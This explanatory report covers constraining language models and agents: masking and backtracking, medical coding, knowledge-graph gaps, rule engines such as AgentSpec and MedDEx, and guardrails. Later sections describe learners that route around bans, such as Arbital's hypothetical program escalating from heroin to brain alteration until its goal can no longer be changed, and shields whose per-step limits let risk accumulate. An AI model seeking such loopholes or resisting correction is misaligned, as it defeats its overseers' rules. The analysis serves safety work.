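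For a real language model, computing h would require summing the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations, so Özgü and colleagues estimate it. For each grammar, they sample 1,000 unconstrained texts from the language model and record which are valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's position in the grammar, the unfinished word and the candidate token.

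In tests with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas about binary numbers, the average divergence from the ideal probabilities was 0.16 with masking and 0.04 with the correction, which did better on 12 of the grammars. The correction did not slow generation down. It also helped on three of four database queries but made the result worse on the fourth, the only one that combined tables. These scores measure how closely the output follows the model's own probabilities, not whether the formulas or queries were right.

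Another approach is to sample several texts in parallel and give each a weight that corrects for the bias in how the program picked its tokens. The program then copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. With enough parallel texts, the results approach the ideal probabilities. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of texts needed by adding a simpler model that estimates the chance of a valid ending (*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*).

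In one test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote function calls, which are instructions to other software. With 16 parallel texts, the look-ahead raised accuracy from 69.7 to 71.6 per cent. On database queries, it raised accuracy from 67.2 to 69.1 per cent with eight texts, but lowered it from 59.8 to 56.2 per cent with a single text. Generation with the look-ahead was 3 to 10 times slower than with no constraint.

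The same experiments showed that masked output can still be invalid when its length is limited. A mask that permits any text with a possible valid ending lets the model keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 128 tokens, nearly 5 per cent of the function calls in one format were invalid despite masking. Dang and colleagues fixed this by also masking tokens after which no valid ending would fit within the limit. This raised validity to 100 per cent and added almost nothing to the running time.

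A program can also backtrack. In the PyTorch example, once it finds that "matrix_rank" is forbidden, it recalculates how likely "matrix" should have been and gets 0.55 per cent instead of 60.46. It keeps the token with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 per cent, and otherwise goes back and picks another. Li and colleagues compared this method with masking on several programming tasks. The table gives the share of first answers that were correct:

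| Task | Model | No constraint | Masking | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 functions that moved in a new software version | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 files from real projects using such functions | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| General programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| General programming (MBPP) | StarCoder2 7B | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

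The first task was designed to provoke the problem, so the large gain there is weak evidence of what to expect in ordinary programming, where the improvement over masking was a few percentage points. In the last row, the model did best with no constraint. Li and colleagues blame the type checker that supplied the mask, which suggests that it rejected some correct programs. Adjusting the probabilities of the permitted tokens cannot undo this over-blocking.

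### Writing a draft first

All these methods restore the model's original relative probabilities for valid texts, but they do not help if the required format leads the model to a worse answer. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with room only for the final answer. With masking, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. When it first wrote a draft with no restrictions, it gave the correct answer, 14.

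In this method, the program adds the draft to the prompt and applies the mask only to the final answer. The draft lets the model work through the problem without the mask and makes the required tokens more likely, which raises α. Average accuracy across six models and four tasks in mathematics and logic rose from 32.9 per cent with masking alone to 43.5 per cent with a draft.

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, they also separated the effect of describing the format in the prompt from the effect of masking. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, and B stands for billions of parameters:

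| Model | Plain prompt | Format described | Format described, with masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Writing a draft before masking recovered nearly all of the loss from masking for the smallest model, but only a third for the 7B model and about half for the largest. More computation alone does not explain the gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a majority vote among 13 masked answers reached 73 per cent, while a single draft followed by masking reached 78 per cent.

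Masking does better when the task is to choose a label. Xu and Bouyarmane tested six models on four classification tasks, and a masked method gave the best accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, correctly classified 4.8 per cent of bank customers' questions without a mask and 24.8 per cent with one, mainly because few of its unmasked answers were on the list of labels. Reasoning before the masked answer often helped here too.

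In another medical study, format was the main obstacle. *Grammar-constrained decoding for structured information extraction with fine-tuned generative models* used a small model to extract facts from clinical trial abstracts. Adding a grammar raised the F1 score, which falls when the model misses facts or extracts wrong ones, from 0.06 to 0.41 for diabetes trials and from 0.05 to 0.47 for glaucoma trials. A perfect score is 1, so many errors remained.

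The names of the fields in a form can affect a model's answers, because the model reads each name before it fills in the field. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 81 to 89 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 61 to 48 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. An expert who changes only the wording of a form should therefore test it again with the model that will use it.

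All these experiments used models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may lose less accuracy under a mask.

### A valid code can be the wrong diagnosis

Restoring the model's probabilities perfectly would not correct the model's own mistakes. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* tested how well GPT-5 assigned procedure codes to operations on a type of brain tumour. The model sometimes wrote codes that do not exist, and it misused real codes about as often. A misused code can easily go unnoticed because a simple look-up only exposes codes that do not exist.

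Constrained decoding replaces non-existent codes with real ones. If the real code is also wrong, only a knowledgeable reader can catch the error, whereas a computer could have caught the non-existent code. A safer design records when the unmasked model would have written something invalid, or when α was very low, and sends those cases to a person.

With an "unable to code" option, a model would not have to guess, but it may not use the option. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on codes for primary care. Most almost never invented a code, but they also rarely declined to choose one, and in some examples a model assigned a code to unintelligible text.

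Restricting a model to valid answers does not ensure that they are correct. When Xu and Bouyarmane restricted a general-purpose model to the full American ICD list, all its answers were valid codes but none was correct. Accuracy was also zero when the model wrote freely and a program chose the most similar code, so the mask did not cause the errors. The Portuguese model did far better, but it had learned from hundreds of thousands of coded certificates.

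Adding a code to the list does not teach the model when to use it. Coutinho and colleagues found 71 certificates from late 2021 with codes that had never appeared in the training data. The model could write the titles of these codes but coded only one of the certificates correctly.

A code missing from the list is worse, because the model cannot write it however much it is trained. An earlier Portuguese study used a list of 1,418 codes, which covers 96.2 per cent of the certificates in the newer test. With that list, the model could not have coded the other 3.8 per cent correctly. With a list from 2019, it would have had to assign every COVID-19 death to another cause.

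A model can return several codes when it is uncertain. Coutinho and colleagues used a small set of already coded certificates to decide how many codes the model should offer so that the right one would be among them about 90 per cent of the time. One code was enough for most certificates, which would let human coders concentrate on the rest.

Checking the answer against the patient's record also helps. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, the protocol for a study of a connective-tissue disorder, requires the model to copy the relevant phrases from a doctor's note. A program discards any phrase that does not appear word for word in the note, and constrained decoding limits the labels the model can attach to the rest. The model can still mislabel a genuine phrase, for example by marking a condition as present when the doctor had ruled it out.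 Some systems use a separate program that applies clinical guidelines to check whether a treatment suits the patient.

### Facts missing from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, two things and the relation between them, such as (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin). A program can arrange these facts in a prefix tree, as it does with codes. After "warfarin interacts with", the model can then write only drugs that the graph lists as interacting with warfarin. This prevents it from inventing an interaction, but also from reporting a real one that nobody has entered.

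Gaps in the graph matter more when an answer depends on several facts. If a graph contains 90 per cent of the relevant facts and the gaps are independent, a chain of three facts is complete only 73 per cent of the time. In practice the gaps tend to cluster, since some subjects get more attention than others. *MissDiag* (2026) tests how question-answering systems handle missing facts. It removes facts from a graph, either at random or in a pattern, such as those closest to the answer, and compares the answers each system gives before and after the removal. The same test would suit a system that masks tokens.

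A mask can only permit or forbid, so it treats a missing fact like a false one. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) avoids this by marking each condition on a candidate answer as satisfied, violated or unknown. If a question asks for drugs that interact with warfarin, the condition is marked unknown, not violated, for a drug with no recorded interaction. Conditions on an answer's type, such as "must be a drug", can still only be satisfied or violated, so a mistake in the graph's labels can exclude a correct answer.

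Other methods try to fill gaps in the graph. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) scores possible missing facts by how well they fit the patterns in the rest of the graph. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) looks for supporting evidence in a collection of texts, and finds that whether a proposed fact is correct often doesn't match whether the evidence can verify it. If a program adds unverified facts to the mask, the constraint enforces them as strictly as expert knowledge.

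Designers can instead let the model name a drug missing from the graph, with a warning that the interaction is unconfirmed. This gives up the guarantee that every statement comes from the graph. If they keep the strict mask, an empty result should read "no interaction recorded", because "no interaction" could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous combination.

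## Rule engines around language models

A language model can write a well-formed instruction that nobody should carry out. For example, constrained decoding would allow "Pour the water onto the laptop" unless someone had written a rule against it. Designers can put such knowledge in a separate program that applies written rules while the system runs. In one design, the model chooses actions and the program checks each one against the rules before it happens. In another, the rules determine the decision, and the model only reads the case beforehand and writes the answer afterwards.

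### Checking each action

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a robot arm or a program that runs code. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. One of their rules stops a household robot from pouring liquid where it would do damage:

Trigger: pour

Condition: not is_into_wettable_object

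Response: stop

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here the moment before the robot pours. The condition is a short piece of ordinary code that checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. If it is not, the response ends the task. A robot told to pour a mug of water onto a laptop can therefore find the mug, fill it and carry it to the laptop, but the rule stops it before it pours.

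A list of permitted targets blocks safe actions when its author forgets something, so the robot will not water a cactus that is missing from the list. With a list of forbidden targets, the robot could instead pour water over any appliance the author had not thought of. Neither list restricts the liquid, so this rule alone would let the robot pour bleach on a houseplant.

The language lets the program respond to a broken rule in four ways: stop the task, run a preset action, ask the user for permission, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose again. The first two are hard constraints on the agent. Asking the user suits cases such as a bank transfer to somebody outside the family, where the right answer depends on facts the program lacks. Letting the model choose again is the weakest response, because it relies on the same model that proposed the forbidden action.

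AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average to check a rule's conditions, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. It is this fast partly because it has no environment model and, unlike a shield, does not work out what could follow from an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* that checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up through individually permitted steps.

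### Code, household robots and cars

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules in three domains, then had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the same domains:

| Domain | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Result with hand-written rules | Risky cases stopped by o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 750 risky instructions | 25 | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | 12 | Robot completed no hazardous task | 95.56% |
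| Driving | 8 law-breaking scenarios | 6 | Car obeyed the law in every run | 5 of 8 scenarios |

The code agent refused many of the risky instructions on its own and tried to run a program in only 422 cases. The rules let 89 of those programs through, but 58 of the 89 did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and found about one in six harmless.

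Without rules, the household robot completed between 0 and 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced this to zero for every type. They also lowered the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.

These results show that the language can express and enforce rules against known hazards. They provide much less evidence about hazards nobody has listed, because the researchers wrote the rules for the code and household domains from descriptions of the risks in the tests, and the driving rules came from FixDrive, which also supplied the driving scenarios. Hand-written rules transfer poorly between domains, since each domain here needed its own set. They can also block harmless actions.

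### What o1's rules missed

Wang and colleagues report that o1's rules for the household robot had a precision of 95.56 per cent (the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous) and a recall of 70.96 per cent (the share of hazardous tasks that the rules blocked). The rules therefore missed about 29 of every 100 hazardous tasks but rarely blocked a safe one.

However, the paper also describes 95.56 per cent as the share of hazardous cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. The arithmetic fits that description. Of the 250 hazardous tasks, o1 saw 25 as examples, which left 225 for the test, and blocking 215 of those gives 95.56 per cent. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, then 215 of the 303 blocked tasks were hazardous, which gives a precision of 70.96 per cent. The paper has probably swapped the labels for precision and recall. If so, the rules missed only about 4 in every 100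 hazardous tasks, but nearly three in ten of the tasks they blocked were safe.

Wang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake. A rule about where to put a lighted candle didn't include a check that the robot was holding one. Another rule, against heating unsuitable objects on a stove, didn't classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe. When the researchers asked o1 for a rule against pouring liquids where the result would be unsafe, it wrote one that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

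Most of these are translation errors, and the driving rules had one too. Cars were supposed to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. In the code domain, the main problem was gaps. Some rules protected only the files o1 had seen in its examples and did not cover similar ones.

### Letting the rules decide

Medical guidelines often specify which treatment follows from which findings, so a program can work through them without a language model. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system called MedDEx on this principle. It handles a case in three steps:

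1. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed set of fields, such as the type of tumour, its size and any earlier treatment.
2. A rule executor, which is a conventional program, calculates anything that follows from those fields and works through the guideline's decision tree. It returns the permitted decision, or several if the guideline leaves a choice.
3. The language model receives the matching part of the guideline and writes the answer.

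In one test case, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour from a patient with lung cancer. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. The model recorded these facts, and the executor calculated the stage as T1b N1 M0, where T describes the tumour's size and local spread, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread.

For cancers without distant spread, the executor first checks whether surgeons have already removed the tumour. This patient's tumour had been removed, so the executor chose the guideline for treatment after surgery. The model then recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's doctor had done. A rival system that left the staging to the model missed the affected lymph node.

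The executor always makes the same decision from the same facts, and a doctor can see which fact led to which branch. That decision determines which guideline is used, but the model could still depart from it when writing the answer.

### Agreement with the guideline

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three benchmarks. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on guideline decision trees. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases in which a system must give both a conclusion and the path to it. LungCURE has 1,000 real lung cancer cases, each in Chinese and English, with the treating doctor's plan. The language models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

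The table gives the scores on the first two benchmarks, out of 100. The other systems compared include some that look up guideline passages and some in which several copies of the model discuss the case. In all of them, the language model makes the decision.

| Test | Model | Model alone | Best rival | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, correct option | Qwen3-8B | 68.77 | 69.36 | 69.70 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.65 | 68.94 | 69.25 |
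| MEGA-CDP, conclusion | Qwen3-8B | 83.17 | 83.71 | 96.29 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.31 | 74.97 | 92.24 |
| MEGA-CDP, path | Qwen3-8B | 77.60 | 76.95 | 80.74 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.70 | 72.89 | 79.12 |

On MEGA-CDP, the executor cut Qwen3-8B's disagreement with the guideline's conclusions by more than three quarters. The gain on MedGUIDE was tiny because the rules often left several options open, and the model had to choose among them. But MedDEx used far fewer model calls and much less time on MedGUIDE than the discussion systems did. It needed two calls and 1.1 seconds per question, compared with about 21 calls and 152 seconds for one of those systems.

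Lu and colleagues built the MEGA-CDP rules behind the score of 96.29 from the same decision trees that define the correct conclusions. If the model fills in every field correctly and the code matches the tree, the executor should reach the right conclusion. The test therefore measures how well a small model can answer the questions in the tree, and how much worse it does when it also has to work through the tree.

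### Wrong readings and wrong rules

LungCURE is harder because the model has to find the facts in real medical records. The first column of results gives the percentage of cases in which MedDEx got T, N and M all correct. The other columns give scores out of 100 for its treatment plan, judged against the doctor's. Each cell gives the Chinese result first and the English second.

| Model | Exact stage | Plan, with the correct stage supplied | Plan, from the record alone |
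|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 / 26.9 | 71.0 / 65.5 | 60.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.3 / 31.9 | 60.9 / 62.5 | 53.9 / 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 / 23.1 | 50.3 / 63.3 | 41.7 / 54.7 |

Even in the best setting, MedDEx got the exact stage wrong in two out of three cases. Every competing method did worse at staging, but one that also uses rules to choose the guideline produced better plans with Qwen3-8B in Chinese.

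Exact staging is a strict test because a mistake in any of the three parts counts as a failure. With Qwen2.5-7B in English, MedDEx got T right in 52 per cent of cases, N in 71 per cent and M in 67 per cent. If these errors were independent, all three would be right about 25 per cent of the time, close to the actual 26.9 per cent.

To find out how much the executor depends on its inputs, Lu and colleagues kept its rules the same and made the inputs progressively worse. They measured how often it chose the treatment scenario implied by the doctor's plan:

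| Inputs to the executor | Same scenario as the doctor |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.0% |
| Stage assigned by the model, not calculated | 65.3% |
| Also without a separate model call for staging | 54.5% |
| Also with a free-text summary in place of fixed fields | 24.7% |

The rules were identical in every row, so the fall of 42 points comes entirely from the inputs. In a further test with the correct stage supplied, agreement was 79.9 per cent. Wrong stages therefore seem to cause much of the full system's disagreement with doctors.

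The remaining 20 per cent is harder to explain. The model may have misread other facts, such as earlier treatment, or the code may not match the guideline. Some doctors may also have departed from the guideline for good reasons. In a cleaner test, specialists would fill in the fields by hand, so that the model's misreadings could not cause any of the disagreement.

Some staging errors do little harm because many stages lead to the same treatment. When Lu and colleagues let the model assign the stage, exact staging accuracy fell by 18.8 points, but agreement with the doctor's plan fell by only 1.3 points. An error matters more if it changes the treatment. If the model overlooks distant spread, the executor will follow its rules correctly but apply the guideline for cancer that has not spread. The tested version also used default values for some missing facts and could not decline to answer,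 so it could reach a firm decision from an incomplete record.

The AI models GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for the rules. Lu and colleagues compared the code with the guidelines, tested it on examples and reviewed it by hand before the evaluation, but they acknowledge that this was not independent clinical validation. Agreement with a guideline also does not show that patients benefit. The system repeats any mistakes in the guideline, and no patient received treatment on its advice.

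### Rules in the prompt

A simpler design puts the rules in the prompt and asks the model to follow them. This makes them soft constraints, because nothing stops the model from ignoring or misapplying them. Lu and colleagues compared the two designs directly by giving the language model and the executor the same patient facts and the correct stage. Each had to choose one of nine treatment scenarios. The figures are percentages of exact matches:

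| Method | All cases | No distant spread | Distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios only | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 |
| Rules added word for word | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Nine worked examples added | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 |
| Majority of five answers | 36.1 | 58.2 | 12.5 |
| Constrained decoding, no reasoning | 12.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Rule executor | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

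Reading the rules helped the model a great deal, but its accuracy in choosing the right scenario was still 20 percentage points below the executor's. Nearly all of this gap comes from patients with distant spread. For them, the executor checks for a treatable mutation, then for progression after earlier treatment, then for the number of tumours, and the order matters. With step-by-step reasoning, the model usually found the right broad group of scenarios, matching the executor's rate, but then picked the wrong scenario within the group. Constrained decoding only ensured that the answer was one of the nine scenarios.

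Today's best models are far more capable than these and may follow written rules more reliably, but a study with larger commercial models also found many errors. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) observed 73 skin cancer patients practising post-surgical wound care on a mock wound. The patients worked through 14 steps and could ask questions of a voice assistant operated by a researcher. The team later gave the 171 recorded questions to language models.

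When given only the conversation so far, seven models made errors in an average of 68 per cent of their answers. Adding the full procedure and a medical handout reduced this to 55 per cent. But the procedure also introduced an error in 35 answers, where the model now told the patient about a later step before the current one was finished. It removed this error from only 7 answers.

The researchers then added explicit rules to the prompt. The models were not to assume anything they could not observe, and not to move on until the patient had completed the current step. Six models still made errors in an average of 47.5 per cent of their answers, and the rates for individual models ranged from 36.3 to 59.1 per cent. The best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1 per cent. Three of the six models were newer than those in the first test, so the improvement is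 not entirely due to the rules.

A rule executor could prevent some of these errors by tracking the current step and releasing the next instruction only after the patient confirms that the step is complete. Preventing others requires information that no rule can supply. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 depended on something outside the written procedure, such as what the patient was holding or had already done. One patient held up a packet and asked whether it was Vaseline, and a model that could not see it answered yes. The medical expert answered that the Vaseline comes in a labelled packet, which lets the patient check. Bali and colleagues recommend this kind of answer when the assistant cannot know but the patient can find out.

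### Learned checkers and dictionary checks

Another option is to train a second model to check the first one's answers. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (LingSante MedGuard Team, 2026) describes such a checker for medical advice. It takes an answer, the patient's details and the relevant criteria, then labels the answer safe or unsafe and gives a reason. It can judge cases that are hard to reduce to if-then rules, but its label is a prediction and can be wrong even when the criteria are right.

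The team also tested whether models use the rules they are given. Supplying the relevant rules changed the average scores of three models without special training in applying rules by between −1.3 and +1.2 points. Models of the same sizes that had this training gained 1.2 to 3.6 points from the rules. Models can learn to use written rules better, but the effect was still small.

The largest version of MedGuard had an average F1 score of 87.4 out of 100 across 11 tests. It did much worse on two tests that matter greatly for patients, scoring 59.1 for dangerous drug combinations and 63.1 for drugs that are unsuitable for a particular patient. Claude Fable 5, a leading general model, scored about the same, with 57.2 and 66.7. Yet a conventional program can easily find a known drug interaction in a database. The MedGuard team used such records to decide which answers were unsafe in the interaction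 examples in its training data. It would be sensible to use the database for known interactions and the learned checker for advice that no database covers.

Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) used a look-up of this kind in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, a study funded by the drug company GSK. They trained a language model to translate Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English. Reviewers found errors in drug names in 59 per cent of the translations. The researchers therefore added a rule that compares the drugs named in the original with those in the translation, using a dictionary that links brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in only one of the two texts, the rule flags the report for further checking.

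In a random sample of 20 reports, the rule caught every drug name the model had invented. It could miss a misspelled name if the correct spelling also appeared elsewhere in the translation. It did not cover other serious errors, such as misreporting whether a reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. A similar comparison for side effects often found mismatches even in human translations, probably because side-effect names contain many ordinary words.

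Hakim and colleagues also tried using the model's uncertainty as a warning sign, but the model tended to be more certain about the translations that reviewers judged less accurate. Although the dictionary rule has a narrower purpose, its result does not depend on the model's confidence.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes another check against a trusted record. A model reads a prescription and suggests directions for the patient. The system makes no suggestion if the model's reading conflicts with the pharmacy's medication catalogue, for example "apply" instead of "take" for a tablet. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, suggests that narrow tasks that can be checked against a reliable reference may be easier to put into practice than fully automated reasoning about drug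 safety.

### Answers that pass every rule

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a broader set of fixed rules on clinical language models. Five checks covered the format of an answer, its completeness, the model's authority to give it, its use of tools and its consistency. When an answer failed a check and the system could not repair it, the system sent the case to a clinician and showed the user only a message to consult a medical professional. With this arrangement, for each of the five models tested, at most 6 per cent of the outputs that reached users broke a rule.

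For the weakest model, the system achieved this by withholding more than half of the answers, which would leave clinicians with a lot of work. When no clinician could take over, between 0 and 50 per cent of answers broke the rules, depending on the model. The checks could often repair a well-formed answer that exceeded the model's authority, but they could rarely repair one in the wrong format.

A larger model, Llama 70B, then answered 2,935 questions based on patient records from three hospital sites. With the checks and the clinician in place, no rule violations reached users, and the system let 98 per cent of the answers through. An emergency physician reviewed 50 of the cases without knowing which answers had passed. The 20 withheld answers, replaced by the standard message, were harmless but lacked critical information.

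Of the 30 answers that had passed every check, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them potentially catastrophic. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, and they included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. The rules did not cover such errors, so the system's safety score counted all five answers as safe. With one reviewer and only 30 answers, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could plausibly be from 7 to 34 per cent.

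## What a learner does inside the permitted set

Some potentially harmful answers passed every check in the hospital test, although nobody had trained the model to get past the checks. Training can make this problem worse, because when a constraint blocks a learner's highest-scoring option, the learner moves to the highest-scoring option that remains, which may do the same harm.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

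In the earlier example, a program saves gas in an empty house by letting the pipes freeze. If the owner forbids it to leave the boiler off for more than 12 hours in a row, the permitted policy that uses the least gas runs the boiler for one hour after every 12 hours off. The pipes still freeze in a hard frost, even though the program follows the rule.

This argument comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The article describes an imaginary program whose goal is human happiness. At first the program tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would score higher, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. The program switches to giving people cocaine. The programmers then penalise every drug on the official list, and the program plans to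 invent a new one. After later bans, it plans to build a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each patch works until the program becomes capable enough to find another way. Eventually it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer change its goal.

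The programmers in Arbital's example use penalties, but *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* makes the same argument about constraints. The program chose the banned behaviour while trying to maximise a score, so that behaviour probably scored high. Similar behaviours are likely to score well for the same reasons. A ban removes one entry from the program's ranking and leaves the rest in the same order, so the program can choose a similar harmful behaviour next without any hidden wish to do harm.

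A ban can even increase the harm. Suppose a program can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

The program chooses plan A. If an expert notices the harm and forbids A, the program chooses B, which is worse.

Arbital says the problem recurs only when the program searches for options that score well, the options are too varied for anyone to describe every near equivalent of a banned one, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loophole, because a designer can check all nine squares. Similarly, the shield's algorithm checks all 54 states of the small water tank. Drug design and advertising offer far more options. The article also compares the problem to how companies respond to a new law by adopting a practice that barely complies.

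In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the argument but questioned its importance. He thought sensible researchers would not build a system that maximises an explicit goal with penalties added for known bad solutions, because the approach looked hopeless for many reasons. Yet many of the controllers described so far combine an explicit reward with a written constraint in this way, and they are protected mainly by having few options.

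### A 34 per cent risk with no rule broken

The way a shield counts risk can also leave a loophole. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system that makes four decisions in a row. Action A is always safe, and action B has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an unsafe state. The designer wants a total risk of at most 10 per cent, which allows the system to take B once.

A probabilistic shield counts only the risk still to come. For action B this is 10 per cent every time, because the system could always choose A from then on. The shield therefore permits B at all four steps, and a policy that takes it each time has a total risk of

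1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or 34 per cent. Every single decision met the shield's limit.

A policy that chose between A and B at random would have a risk of about 19 per cent. But if B earns even slightly more reward than A, training pushes the policy towards B at every step. An engineer who tested the shield with random actions would therefore underestimate the risk after training.

A shield could instead track earlier risks and permit B only once. Könighofer and colleagues note that this approach is hard to compute and tends to be too cautious, because it blocks B even when the earlier risk passed without harm. Forbidding B altogether works here, but in other environments the same strictness can leave no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Dividing the limit equally between the steps would also rule out B, because it would allow a risk of only about 2.6 per cent at each step. Könighofer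 and colleagues choose the forward-looking shield and acknowledge that a policy that follows it may exceed the intended total risk.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective for long enough must do harm. In their model, a person's utility, U, rises with each of L attributes of the world. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, restricts which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor. A robot receives an objective that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and it improves this objective as far as the limit allows.

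Their example is a program that recommends content to the users of a website. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer puts only revenue and engagement in the objective. If every floor is zero and the website starts with little revenue, the numbers could develop like this:

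| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value.

According to the paper's first theorem, if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

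This alone does not mean that the person is worse off, because the gains may be worth more than the losses. The second theorem gives two conditions that together make a loss certain. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that any extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising the objective then eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first condition typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it.

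The theorem does not apply if the objective includes everything the person values, or if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. It also does not guarantee a loss when the attributes trade off at a constant rate. If utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum is limited to 10, exchanging one for the other never lowers the total. The model also assumes that the attributes compete. Better insulation can make a house more comfortable and cut its gas bill, so a program that improved one would not have to worsen the other. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, and a robot that stopped midway in the example would have done good.

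### Whether a constraint on the missing feature is enough

An expert constraint can raise the floor of an omitted attribute. In the recommendation example, the final state depends on which floors the expert raises and how far:

| Constraint | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity at least 5 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
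| Diversity and well-being at least 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

Protecting diversity alone helps, but well-being still falls to zero. Protecting both at the right level gives the best possible result. A stricter limit leaves the program no resources to improve anything, so utility stays at 16. A constraint therefore removes the problem only if it covers every omitted attribute that the program could sacrifice and still leaves enough resources to raise utility.

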